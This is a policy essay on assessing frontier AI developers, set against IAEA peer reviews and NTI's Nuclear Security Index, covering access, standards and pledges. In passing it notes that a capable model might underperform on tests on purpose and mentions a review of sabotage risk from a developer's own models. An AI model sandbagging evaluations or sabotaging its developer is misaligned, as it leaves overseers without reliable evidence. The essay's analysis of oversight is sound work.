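# Nuclear security peer review and indices as models for assessing AI developers

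## What nuclear security reviews and AI company ratings set out to measure

Nuclear security is the protection of nuclear material and facilities against theft, sabotage and other malicious acts. There are two established ways to judge how well a country provides this protection. A government can invite a team of foreign specialists, organised by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency), to review its laws and sites and report back confidentially. Alternatively, an outside organisation can publish a ranking of countries based on the documents it can find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-governmental organisation, does this in its Nuclear Security Index.

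AI developers, here meaning the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now face roughly the same two kinds of assessment. Researchers grade them from outside, and a few evaluators get some internal access. People who design, commission or read these assessments soon run into problems that nuclear specialists faced earlier: how assessors get access, which standard applies, and whether a good score means that anything is protected.

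### Security, safety and safeguards

Nuclear safety concerns accidents, while nuclear security concerns deliberate acts. The IAEA's glossary of safety and security terms (2022) defines safety as proper operating conditions, the prevention of accidents and the limiting of their consequences. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 was a safety failure because nobody meant to cause it. The drone strikes on nuclear facilities in Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, the lead items in the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), fall under security.

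Safeguards are checks that a state does not divert nuclear material or technology to weapons. The European Nuclear Society says their purpose is to detect misuse early. Iran is an ongoing case, and in July 2026 the Stimson Center described the fate of its highly enriched uranium as still uncertain. The IAEA excludes safeguards from its security guidance, though it acknowledges that no exact line separates safety from security, since some measures, such as a locked gate, serve both.

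For an assessor, the most important difference between a safeguards inspection and a security review is who is under suspicion. A safeguards inspector has to consider that the state may be cheating. In a security review, the state and the reviewers are on the same side, and the adversary is a thief, a saboteur or a disloyal employee. This is a large part of why security reviews can rely on invitation and goodwill, while safeguards inspections need legal obligations.

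Assessing AI developers combines the jobs of nuclear security, safety and safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that assessors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction. Only theft, along with tampering, corresponds at all closely to nuclear security. A model that pursues the wrong goal is closer to a safety problem, and an assessor who suspects that a company has misdescribed its own tests is in the position of a safeguards inspector.

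### A confidential visit and a public ranking

The IAEA has run the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) since 1995. It is a peer review, in which practitioners from comparable organisations make an on-site assessment against an agreed standard. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025), every mission is voluntary and begins with a request from the country, which chooses among five modules: national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, radioactive material and computer security. More than 60 countries have hosted missions since the first ones went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. The host agrees to give the reviewers access, and they compare what they find with international guidelines, in particular the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and the IAEA's own security guidance. They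 then write up good practices and recommendations for the host. After a mission to the United States, the IAEA's director general handed the final report to the deputy energy secretary at a ceremony in Vienna, according to the US National Nuclear Security Administration's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service bilateral meeting with IAEA* (2024).

Everyone else learns much less. A seven-member team visited Pakistan from 28 September to 9 October 2026, in the 112th mission by the count of Business Standard's *Pakistan has 'robust' nuclear security regime* (2026). The team reviewed the national legal framework and visited one site, a civilian power reactor in Karachi that shut permanently in 2021. The IAEA then announced that Pakistan had a "robust" security regime and that the site applied it appropriately. It also made recommendations but did not publish them, according to ABC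 Color's *El OIEA evalúa por primera vez la seguridad nuclear de Pakistán* (2026). The Indian news site Rediff ran the story as *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026), which extended the finding to an arsenal of some 170 warheads, although the reported itinerary included no weapons.

NTI scores countries from public information, without needing an invitation, together with its research partner Economist Enterprise (Economist Impact in the previous edition). The latest edition of the Index, NTI (2026), came out on 15 September 2026 and contains three rankings. The first covers protection against theft in the 22 countries that hold at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. NTI cites the IAEA's estimate that about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for one explosive device. The second ranking covers the 154 countries and areas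 with less material or none, which could still serve as hiding places or transit routes. The third covers 48 countries and areas with facilities that someone might sabotage.

The Index gives each country a score from 0 to 100, which news outlets repeat. The United States fell from 76 to 66 in 2026, the largest drop for any country since the Index began, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS's *미·러 핵 안보 급격히 악화…북한·이란 최하위권* (2026). NTI's main reason was that White House orders had weakened the independence of the American nuclear regulator. Russia scored 47, and North Korea came last of the 22 countries with 25.

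So a host government gets detailed advice that the public cannot read, and the public gets a number that no site visit stands behind.

### Why both methods are indirect

NTI's *Economist Impact Methodology*, written for the 2023 edition of the Index, says that nuclear security is hard to observe because of a legacy of secrecy and a lack of internationally agreed quantitative performance indicators. An aviation regulator can count crashes per million flights, but nobody has agreed on what to count when assessing a guard force.

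The researchers wanted facility-level evidence but concluded that they could not get it, because the details of security arrangements are too sensitive. They therefore scored mainly what a country's regulations require, although some countries publish only a minority of their nuclear security regulations, and Israel and North Korea publish none. This kind of measure is called an input-based indicator. It records what a government or company has adopted, such as a law, a policy or a budget, but not what the adoption achieves. The researchers warn in their methodology that a score of 100 does not mean perfect security and a score of 0 does not mean a total lack of it.

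The absence of theft does not help much either, because ten years without one may mean that the protection is good or that no competent thief tried. Telling these apart requires a performance test, in which people or software try to defeat the protection. Without one, the validity of the score (the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure) depends on the assumption that countries with better rules have better-protected sites. That may well be true on average, but it is a weak basis for judging any one site.

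Outsiders face the same problem with AI developers, and in some ways a worse one. The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft doesn't show up as a gap in an inventory, as missing plutonium would. Outsiders also see little of how a company guards its weights or what it does with models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company publishes test results, readers usually cannot tell under what conditions the tests ran or whether anyone softened or withheld the bad findings.

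Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Companies hold back details of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because those details could themselves help someone make one. Brundage and colleagues raise another obstacle, which is that a capable model might deliberately perform badly in a test. I don't think this problem has a close counterpart in nuclear security.

 Plutonium weighs the same whether or not an inspector is in the room.

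### The kinds of AI assessment

Assessments of AI developers differ mainly in how far past the published material the assessor gets.

A scorecard is a public grading of several developers on the same indicators, compiled mostly from outside the companies. One example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The graders see published policies, system cards (the documents in which a company describes a new model's abilities, risks and test results) and whatever the companies choose to tell them. Scorecards are the closest AI equivalent of the NTI Index.

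Ratings of safety frameworks are narrower. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates developers' risk management using published policies of this kind. A rater who reads only the text can judge whether a commitment is clear and demanding, but not whether staff keep it when a launch date is close.

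Government testers have access to the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed. These tests provide better evidence about a model than any document can, but little evidence about who in the company could steal its weights.

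An audit also examines the company, and here it means an independent assessment that checks a developer's claims against a stated standard, using non-public access. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look at model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, which they regard as the peak of current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they concede that nobody can yet deliver either of the top two levels. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took a small step in this direction in 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on one kind of risk, sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments,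 including METR, so they have some stake in the call for more auditing. Their complaint about access is easier to accept, since developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access. The argument for embedding is that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company alters the model or the software around it, and an evaluator who is still there has a chance of noticing the change. Continuous verification, the top level of the four-level scale, would need a similar arrangement. The danger is that an evaluator who spends months among the staff comes to see things as they do.

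None of these is a peer review in the nuclear sense, because the assessors are researchers, officials or professional evaluators rather than people who run security at a comparable company.

### "An IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal to borrow from nuclear practice is an "IAEA for AI", which people have argued over for years. They usually mean something like the IAEA's safeguards inspectorate rather than its security peer reviews. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, by Brundage, describes a version with two ingredients, access and credibility. Inspectors would know where the largest data centres are, check that chips do not go missing and that nobody smuggles out weights, and audit the biggest systems against safety and security standards. Credibility would come from an international staff that all sides regard as expert and neutral. The audits overlap with what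 a security reviewer does, but the data-centre inspections are safeguards work applied to chips instead of uranium.

Brundage favours the idea and thinks computing supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones because few firms make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. He also acknowledges its limits. Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about it. Inspectors can measure enrichment more easily than they can establish whether a government has decided to build a weapon. He expects the same problem with AI, since a thousand smaller data centres would be much harder to watch than ten giant ones, and a company might switch off an important safeguard in minutes.

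*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), a paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), starts from State evaluation. In this roughly annual process, the IAEA's safeguards department decides whether a country is keeping its obligations. Its analysts compare what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and all other information, including open sources. Krawec listed 24 tools from this process, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and judged feasibility on technical, institutional, political and time-related grounds.

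She discusses three of them at length. The IAEA's open-source database collects news, papers and company announcements automatically, and analysts confirm or discard each entry. She rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Developers would disclose incidents or the results of red-teaming (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) beyond what they publish now. She rates a confidential, itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre as least feasible of the three, since it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

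Krawec states that she argues neither for nor against an "IAEA for AI". The ratings are her own judgements, and she has not tried out any of the tools. She says the IAEA's method works because analysts check each stream of information against the others. Her favourite tool, an open-source database for AI, would have no inspection data and few declarations to check against if it were built alone, so it would be useful for keeping track of the industry but rather weak as verification. In her ratings, feasibility falls as a tool demands more from the party under examination. IPPAS is interesting in that light because it gets foreign experts onto the site even though it depends entirely on consent.

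### What might carry over

The first feature of nuclear practice worth testing on AI developers is voluntary hosting. It needs no treaty or new inspectorate, but a country with something to hide can choose not to request a visit. The second is confidential findings. A host has more reason to be open with reviewers who will not publish its weaknesses, but outsiders get only a general description, such as "robust". The third is input-based indicators, which outsiders can use to score sites they will never enter.

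The main worry about the indicators is that a score may reward paperwork. The United Arab Emirates raised its mark for security and control measures from 66 to 86 between the 2023 and 2026 editions of the Index. The improvements listed in Gulf News' *UAE jumps to fourth globally in nuclear security ranking* (2026) are largely stronger requirements for facility protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting. These may well have improved protection, but the score doesn't show whether they did. NTI partly addressed this problem in 2026, when it began to give extra credit to countries whose regulations mandate regular testing of security plans and systems. But a country earns that credit for having the rule, whatever the tests find. Similarly, a developer could earn marks for a framework that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, even if nobody outside the company yet knew the results.

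## Getting access: invitation, public pledge or legal duty

An assessor needs either the site operator's consent or a law that makes consent unnecessary to see more than published documents. IPPAS requires consent throughout, and the host government has a say in almost everything the reviewers see once they arrive.

### From the request to the exit meeting

The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) set out the procedure, which usually takes nine to twelve months from formal request to final report. An undecided government can ask for a briefing or a workshop first. Pakistan did this two years ahead. According to the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority (PNRA)'s *National Workshop on International Physical Protection Advisory Services (IPPAS)* (2024), 26 people spent three days in Islamabad in September 2024 learning how to prepare for a mission.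 They came from PNRA, the atomic energy commission, the foreign ministry and the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

The government sends a short letter asking for a mission "at the earliest opportunity" and naming a contact. The guidelines include a draft of the letter. The IAEA cannot begin without this request.

The IAEA then appoints a staff member to handle the arrangements and, with the host's consent, a team leader from another member state. Both go to the host country for a preparatory meeting. The guidelines set this meeting three to four months before the mission, while the IAEA's *Overview of IPPAS* (2023), a set of slides for Japan's preparatory meeting, gives four to eight. The gap was longer in Japan, where the meeting took place in Tokyo in September 2023 and the team was at the Mihama power plant in July 2024.

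The two sides make most of the decisions about access at this meeting. They settle which facilities the team will visit, which topics it will cover, whom it will interview and when, and how it will handle its notes. The host chooses which modules to include, so missions vary widely in breadth. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a follow-up mission to Switzerland was the first to cover all five modules. Because both sides have to agree on the scope, the IAEA can't insist on visiting a site that the host doesn't want to show.

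At least a month before the mission, the host sends a package of non-confidential documents in English. The package contains laws and regulations, public descriptions of the sites, and material on the regulator's structure and staffing, licensing procedures, and inspection and enforcement practice. The government can choose to provide sensitive documents later, during the visit. The guidelines also include sample questions for each topic and encourage hosts to prepare their answers, or to go further and assess themselves in advance. This is sensible in a review meant to help the host, because the preparation does some good whatever the reviewers say afterwards. However, it makes fluent answers weak evidence of what staff would know without preparation.

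A mission normally lasts ten working days. In the typical timetable on the IAEA's slides, the team spends less than two full days at a nuclear facility. It arrives on a Sunday, interviews the national authorities on Monday and Tuesday, travels to the facility and starts looking round on Wednesday, and continues there on Thursday. On Friday it returns to the hotel and starts drafting, which takes up nearly all the remaining time apart from half a day for a social event. Missions that cover more sites need a different timetable, but a review reported in the news as lasting twelve days may still include little time on site.

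The reviewers read, interview and observe. The IAEA calls interviews possibly the most important part of a mission. Reviewers use them to get individual opinions and check what they have seen on site, but under the guidelines an interview should not become an interrogation or a test. If the host organisation agrees, the team may also watch security equipment in use, a contingency exercise or a regulator's inspection. The members compare findings every working day, and each writes technical notes that the others review. They reach conclusions by consensus, according to an IAEA leaflet (2016).

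Before the exit meeting, the host's officials read a working draft. They can correct misunderstandings and comment on the wording "from a presentational standpoint". At the meeting, the team leader presents the findings and hands over a confidential draft report. The host then has four weeks to send comments.

The IAEA's guidelines describe a mission as neither a regulatory inspection nor an audit against set codes. The IAEA also acknowledges in them that a team may lack the time or the sensitive information to judge whether a site's protection is effective. The guidelines give two examples of such information. The first is the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers a site must be able to withstand. The second is how long the barriers would delay an intruder and how long the guards would take to arrive. If the guards take longer to arrive than the barriers delay the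 intruder, counting from the moment of detection, they arrive too late. Reviewers who don't have these times cannot make the comparison. For the design basis threat, the IAEA asks reviewers only to establish that the state deals with it through a systematic process.

A team still has plenty to judge, and the guidelines say that it "can and should be judgmental". But it mainly judges whether a country's arrangements follow international guidance and whether staff carry them out, which is different from judging whether those arrangements would stop an attacker.

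### What the Pakistan mission could support

Pakistan's mission in the autumn of 2026 was ordinary in size and length. According to BolNews' *Pakistan's Nuclear Security*, the team saw the decommissioning work and spent fuel storage at KANUPP, a closed reactor in Karachi, and met officials from the regulator and the atomic energy commission.

The IAEA said, in a statement quoted by Rediff, that Pakistan "has established a robust nuclear security regime". It made a more limited claim about implementation, that the regime "was observed to be appropriately implemented at the facility visited". The evidence for the first claim is reasonably good on law and regulation, because a country has one set of nuclear security regulations, and a team of specialists can read it and question the people who wrote it. What they learn holds wherever in the country those regulations apply.

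Practice, by contrast, varies from site to site, so what the team saw at KANUPP may not hold elsewhere. The site still matters, since a saboteur could attack the spent fuel at a closed reactor. But the team did not visit any of Pakistan's working power reactors, and KANUPP was not chosen at random. A host that has to agree to the itinerary will tend to offer places it is comfortable showing. There is no sign that Pakistan chose KANUPP to hide something elsewhere, but an outside reader cannot rule that out, and so cannot treat the site as representative of the others.

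The mission supports no conclusion about nuclear weapons. Warheads were not on its itinerary, and its main legal standard, the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, covers only peaceful facilities and materials. Officers attended the 2024 workshop, but the review did not include their arsenal.

Rediff's headline writer added the "clean chit" for the weapons. Another Indian outlet, the Daily Excelsior, ran nearly the same text under an accurate headline about the "nuclear security regime". Rediff also mistakenly said in its opening sentence that the IAEA had affirmed Pakistan's commitment to nuclear safety, which is a different subject from nuclear security.

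Pakistani officials also overstated the result, though by less. The regulator's chairman said the experts' insights "validate our robust physical protection measures", BolNews reported. Radio Pakistan's *IAEA completes IPPAS mission in Pakistan* (2026) quotes him as saying that the mission reflected Pakistan's "transparent, responsible and rigorous regulatory oversight". Officials were presenting the advisory visit as a validation by the day the team finished, and the IAEA's own choice of adjective made this easy.

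The adjective does carry some information, though, because the public wording varies between missions. After a mission to Bangladesh, the IAEA's team noted a commitment to "pursue" a robust regime and acknowledged that parts of the regulatory framework were at an early stage, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That mission also lasted 12 days, but it covered transport and computer security as well, and its eight members saw two sites: a power plant under construction and a research reactor. Readers can therefore learn more by comparing several statements than by reading one. The statements would be more useful if they also included who proposed the sites, how many others there were and what the reviewers asked for but did not get.

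### Who hosts and who stays away

The IAEA's list of its first 100 missions runs to mid-2023 and includes 60 countries. Sixty of the missions went to Europe, including five to Ukraine. Countries with nuclear weapons can also host missions. By mid-2023, Britain and France had each hosted two, and the United States and China one each. The United States hosted again in 2024, when a nine-person team visited a research facility at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico (IAEA, 2024).

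The list of countries that had hosted missions by mid-2023 includes Iran, which hosted one in 2004, but not Russia, India, Israel or North Korea. North Korea is not an IAEA member. Russia is a member, and Russian experts were on the teams that went to Pakistan and Bangladesh.

The list of hosts is clearly not a reliable guide to which countries are well protected. A government may not host a visit because its sites are weak, because it distrusts foreign visitors, or because it regards everything nuclear as a military secret, and the list doesn't show which. For anyone worried about theft, the motive matters less than the fact that some of the states with the most material to protect went decades without a visit, including Pakistan, which did not host one until the programme's 31st year.

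No treaty closes this gap. The amended Convention has no measures of its own to check whether its parties implement it. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2019* (2019) takes this point from an earlier study, which described IPPAS as an important way to make up for this. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) repeats the principle behind this arrangement, that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State".

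### A pledge to accept invitations

A public promise falls between a free choice and a legal duty. At the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit in The Hague, 35 governments sponsored a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security. According to the summit's *Update on Joint Statement on Strengthening Nuclear Security Implementation*, the signatories promised to implement the main IAEA security guidance and to accept voluntary peer reviews. The Netherlands sent the statement to the IAEA that October on the group's behalf, and the IAEA circulated it as Information Circular 869 (INFCIRC/869).

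The guidance had been optional until then, and NTI's *INFCIRC 869 Guide for Implementation and Building Confidence* counts the commitment to implement it among the most important results of the summits. NTI's *INFCIRC869 Implementation Guide* notes that IPPAS missions use the same family of IAEA documents as their reference, so a signatory that invites a team is asking it to check roughly what the government has promised to do.

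The Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Certified Training* is much softer on enforcement, describing the signatories as acting "at their own discretion". Even without that wording, a government that promises to accept voluntary reviews but never requests one hasn't clearly broken its promise.

Comparing the IAEA's list of signatories with its list of missions gives a rough idea of what countries did after the pledge. At least six signatories (Denmark, Israel, Italy, Morocco, Spain and Viet Nam) had not hosted a mission by mid-2023, almost nine years after the pledge. Others, including Mexico, Georgia and the Philippines, had hosted missions only before they signed. The total number of missions rose modestly, from 19 in 2009–2013 to 25 in 2015–2019, and some of the increase came from countries that are not on the original statement, such as Malaysia and Madagascar. The summits were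 also promoting peer review in general during these years, so even the rise among signatories can't all be attributed to the pledge.

Still, unlike a bare invitation, the pledge created a list of states that have promised to accept reviews. Anyone can now ask the Danish or Spanish government why it hasn't had one. The statement remains open to new members, and Switzerland joined in 2020. Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant (2019), in *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews*, wanted to go further and make reviews on the IPPAS model general and sustained, so that hosting one became normal practice.

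### What AI developers have agreed to, and what they owe

AI developers face the same range of arrangements, from voluntary to legally required, but the different kinds all appeared within about two years.

Testing agreements with government institutes are the least binding arrangement. In August 2024 the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by arrangement with developers. A company can stop cooperating with either institute without breaking the law.

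In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised that month that OpenAI would do the same. These pledges offer much deeper access than INFCIRC/869, because an evaluator who works in the building sees far more than a team that stays for two weeks. They are, if anything, less binding, because each is one company's promise about itself, which the company can reinterpret.

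How much an embedded evaluator can see depends on terms too detailed for a one-line promise, including who selects the evaluators, who can dismiss them, whether they may see models that the company uses only internally, and what happens when a manager refuses a request. In nuclear peer review, the host and reviewers must agree on sites, interviews and the handling of notes at a preparatory meeting months before the visit, and they exchange a record of what they agreed. An AI developer and its evaluators could do the same now. If they published the record, outsiders could at least check later findings against the access that the evaluators had.

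The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is closer to INFCIRC/869. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it, and it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, as NDTV Profit reported. The nuclear record suggests that some signatories will do more than they would have done otherwise, others will carry on as before, and the list of names will be useful mainly to people who are prepared to follow up with the signatories. The Accord has the advantage that six companies are easier to follow up with than 35 governments. However, a company that hires its own external auditor has a good deal of control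 over what the auditor looks at.

Two California bills fall between a public pledge and a legal duty. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers that chose to apply. Certification would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits, a stronger incentive than IPPAS can offer, since its hosts get little more than advice and some good publicity. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Such rules may improve the audits that take place, but they do not require any company to give auditors access.

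Illinois's SB 315 creates a legal duty by requiring annual audits from 2028. The annual schedule matters as much as the compulsion, because an audit falls due without anyone having to suspect a developer of anything or persuade it that the time is right. The drawback of a fixed date is that the company can tidy up beforehand, much as an IPPAS host can rehearse its answers.

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including by demanding documents. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through technical interfaces, or even to source code. A developer that refuses access risks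 a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No IPPAS team has had comparable powers. But the Commission has to decide to use its powers, and they focus on access to the model. To find out whether an engineer could steal the weights, an assessor would also need to question staff and inspect the building.

### When an invitation is enough

The usual argument for requiring a state's consent to nuclear security reviews is sovereignty. No higher authority can send inspectors into a state, so without a new treaty they can enter only by invitation. This argument does not apply to companies, which are subject to national law and already admit tax inspectors, fire inspectors and, in the case of banks, bank examiners.

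The analogy between a developer and a host state is also slightly off. A developer is more like the company that operates a nuclear plant, and operators cannot turn their regulator away. Under the IPPAS guidelines, the host government should help ensure the operator's full cooperation with the visiting team. One of the IAEA's sample suggestions to a host is that its regulator should consider "introducing unannounced inspections" of operators. Nuclear security therefore combines compulsory domestic inspection with invited peer review, which checks how well the domestic system works. An AI regime that copied only the invited review would lack the compulsory inspection that the review builds on.

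A second advantage of consent, which could extend to AI companies, is that a host that has asked for help has a reason to discuss its weaknesses, and reviewers learn most from people who talk openly. Employees under compulsion tend to answer only what they are asked, often with a lawyer present. Nobody has run the same review both ways, so it is hard to say how much a legal duty reduces candour. It probably does reduce it, but that would be a poor reason to have no duty at all, because a company can have both kinds of review. Banks, for example, have examiners required by law and also hire consultants.

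However, the developers that accept invited reviews may mainly be those that are already fairly careful, in which case the reviews can improve good security but leave the worst unchanged. Partial coverage is fine for something like staff training, where each company's improvement is valuable on its own. It is much less reassuring when one careless developer could release a dangerous model or have its weights stolen, because the care taken by other developers does not undo that.

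An invitation is enough when a review is mainly meant to help the host improve and nobody outside has to rely on the result. A developer that wants experienced security staff from other firms to criticise its defences should invite them, and governments should mostly stay out of it. But if somebody else will act on the result, such as a regulator deciding whether to allow a release or a customer deciding whether to trust the company with sensitive data, the assessor needs a right to see things the developer would prefer not to show. A legal duty is also necessary when the developer's honesty is in question, and after an incident, when a company has the strongest reasons to delay a visit.

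A legal duty to grant access should specify what the assessor can see, because an "annual audit" can mean ten days of access to everything or an afternoon with the compliance department. At a minimum, the law would have to set a deadline for access, impose a penalty for refusal large enough to matter to the company, and let the assessor choose some of the systems, sites and interviewees. It should also require the assessor to report any refusal. Pakistan's regulator could describe its review as validation partly because outsiders don't know what the review team asked to see.

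## Choosing the standard and the reviewers

Once assessors have access, they need a standard to compare the site with. Nuclear review teams use one that governments negotiated over decades and that no host can change on its own before a visit. AI assessors have to choose among several partial standards, some of which the developers wrote themselves.

### What an IPPAS team measures against

The legal part of the nuclear standard is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. In 2005 its parties agreed an amendment that extended their duties to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport, though it entered into force only in May 2016. The treaty's duties are general, so a review team judges specifics such as staff vetting procedures against INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection. The fifth revision dates from 2011, and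 the IAEA is preparing the next one.

INFCIRC/225 is also number 13 in the Nuclear Security Series, the IAEA's library of guidance. The series has four tiers. Fundamentals set out the objective of a national system, Recommendations cover what a state should do to meet it, Implementing Guides cover ways of doing so, and Technical Guidance gives the details. According to Nilsson and colleagues, every item a team reviews corresponds to an article or obligation in the top-tier documents. In Australia in 2013, for example, the team compared national legislation with numbers 13 and 14 in the series. It found that the legislation comprehensively covered the state's obligation to maintain a protection regime, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Mission Report*.

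The IAEA tells reviewers that its guidelines are not all-inclusive and should not limit them, and it accepts that countries may protect nuclear material in different ways. Reviewers therefore have to use their judgement, and two competent teams could reach somewhat different findings at the same site.

The IAEA marked the 100th mission of its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* in 2023 by publishing 100 good practices from its reviews. These practices give some idea of what each of the five modules covers.

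| Module | What the team reviews | A published good practice |
|---|---|---|
| National regime | Laws, the regulator, licensing, threat assessment, links with police and intelligence agencies | Inspectors who work permanently at power reactors |
| Nuclear facility | Security plans, staff vetting, detection, barriers, armed response | Regular mock attacks to test a research reactor's response force |
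| Transport | Protection of nuclear material on the move | A control centre that tracks every shipment in real time |
| Radioactive material | Sources used in medicine, industry and farming, including in countries with no nuclear material | A two-person rule whenever a source leaves its site |
| Computer security | National policy and the networks at each facility | A copy of a power plant's digital systems that testers can attack freely |

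Most hosts choose the first two. In 2023 the IAEA was developing a sixth module, on using material accounting to detect theft.

A team's findings come in three forms. A recommendation is advice on something the host should improve, and it must be based on the Convention, the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources or the top two tiers of guidance. A suggestion is an optional improvement, which can be based on the lower tiers of guidance or on what other countries do well. A good practice is an arrangement that exceeds international obligations and other countries might copy.

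Canada's mission in October 2015 produced three recommendations, 30 suggestions and 21 good practices, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada chooses to share IAEA security report* (2016). One recommendation concerned a review of the regulator's resources, and the other two concerned computer security. The IAEA's own sample suggestion is typical, in that a regulator need only "consider" unannounced inspections.

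These counts are unreliable as scores. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *2013 IAEA IPPAS mission to Australia* reports nine recommendations, and its *2017 IAEA IPPAS follow-up mission to Australia* reports four. Australia may well have improved, but the number also depends on the scope of the visit and who was on the team. The labels are also an unreliable guide to severity, because they partly reflect the authority of the document behind a finding. A serious weakness that only the technical guidance addresses could be labelled a suggestion.

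### What AI assessors could use instead

AI has no agreed counterpart to INFCIRC/225. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, described its members' current practices in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) and said that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time". It added that assessors design their tests differently, which makes results hard to compare.

The most readily available standard is the developer's own safety framework. It is specific to the company's models, and checking whether a company keeps its public promises is useful. But the company wrote those promises and can change them. In May 2025, days before it first released a model under its stricter "ASL-3" security standard, Anthropic revised the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It may have had good reasons, since few firms could stop such a person. But a company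 that failed under the old text might have passed under the new one without any change to its security.

Auditing a company only against its own framework also creates the wrong incentives. The easiest way to do well is to promise little, because demanding rules give the company more ways to fail. States, too, review each other against rules they wrote, in INFCIRC/225, but they wrote them together, so a government that dislikes a paragraph can't remove it without persuading the others.

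An auditor can reduce the circularity by using the version of the framework in force when the audit period began and listing every later change. Outsiders can also judge the text of the framework itself, as in one rating that uses 65 criteria.

The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is more helpful on method, and divides outside assessment into three functions. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's tests by rerunning them or asking whether they measure the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, might wrongly reward puzzle-solving rather than the ability to break into real systems. In robustness testing, the assessor brings its own methods and may try to get round the model's safeguards. In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

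This guidance will help an assessor check a test, but not decide how much danger is too much. Confirmation also takes the developer's framework as given. Developers wrote the guidance for developers, and it unsurprisingly lets them choose when and how deeply to engage assessors, based on what they think is most likely to produce useful results. The developer being assessed therefore keeps control of the scope.

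The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes from outside the industry. A developer that signs it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to write a safety framework, follow it and give the EU's AI Office access to it. They must name the attackers that their security should withstand, including outside criminals and insiders. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they search for qualified ones and find none.

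The Code partly removes this circularity, because outsiders decided what a framework must contain and a regulator can read the finished framework. The developer still decides much of the content, including how much risk it considers acceptable.

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a more concrete standard for one risk, the theft of model weights, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers. A developer at level 1 can probably keep out amateurs. Level 2 adds opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, and level 3 adds criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 adds routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, and level 5 adds those agencies' top-priority operations.

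RAND's security levels are close to the nuclear idea of a design basis threat, which the state sets and the operator builds its protection to match. They also give an assessor something to test. Google DeepMind used them in the 2025 version of its safety framework to recommend stronger security for models that cross more dangerous thresholds. DeepMind itself decided which level each threshold called for, whereas in nuclear security the state would decide. The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a company could reach level 5 and still release a model that helps its customers make weapons.

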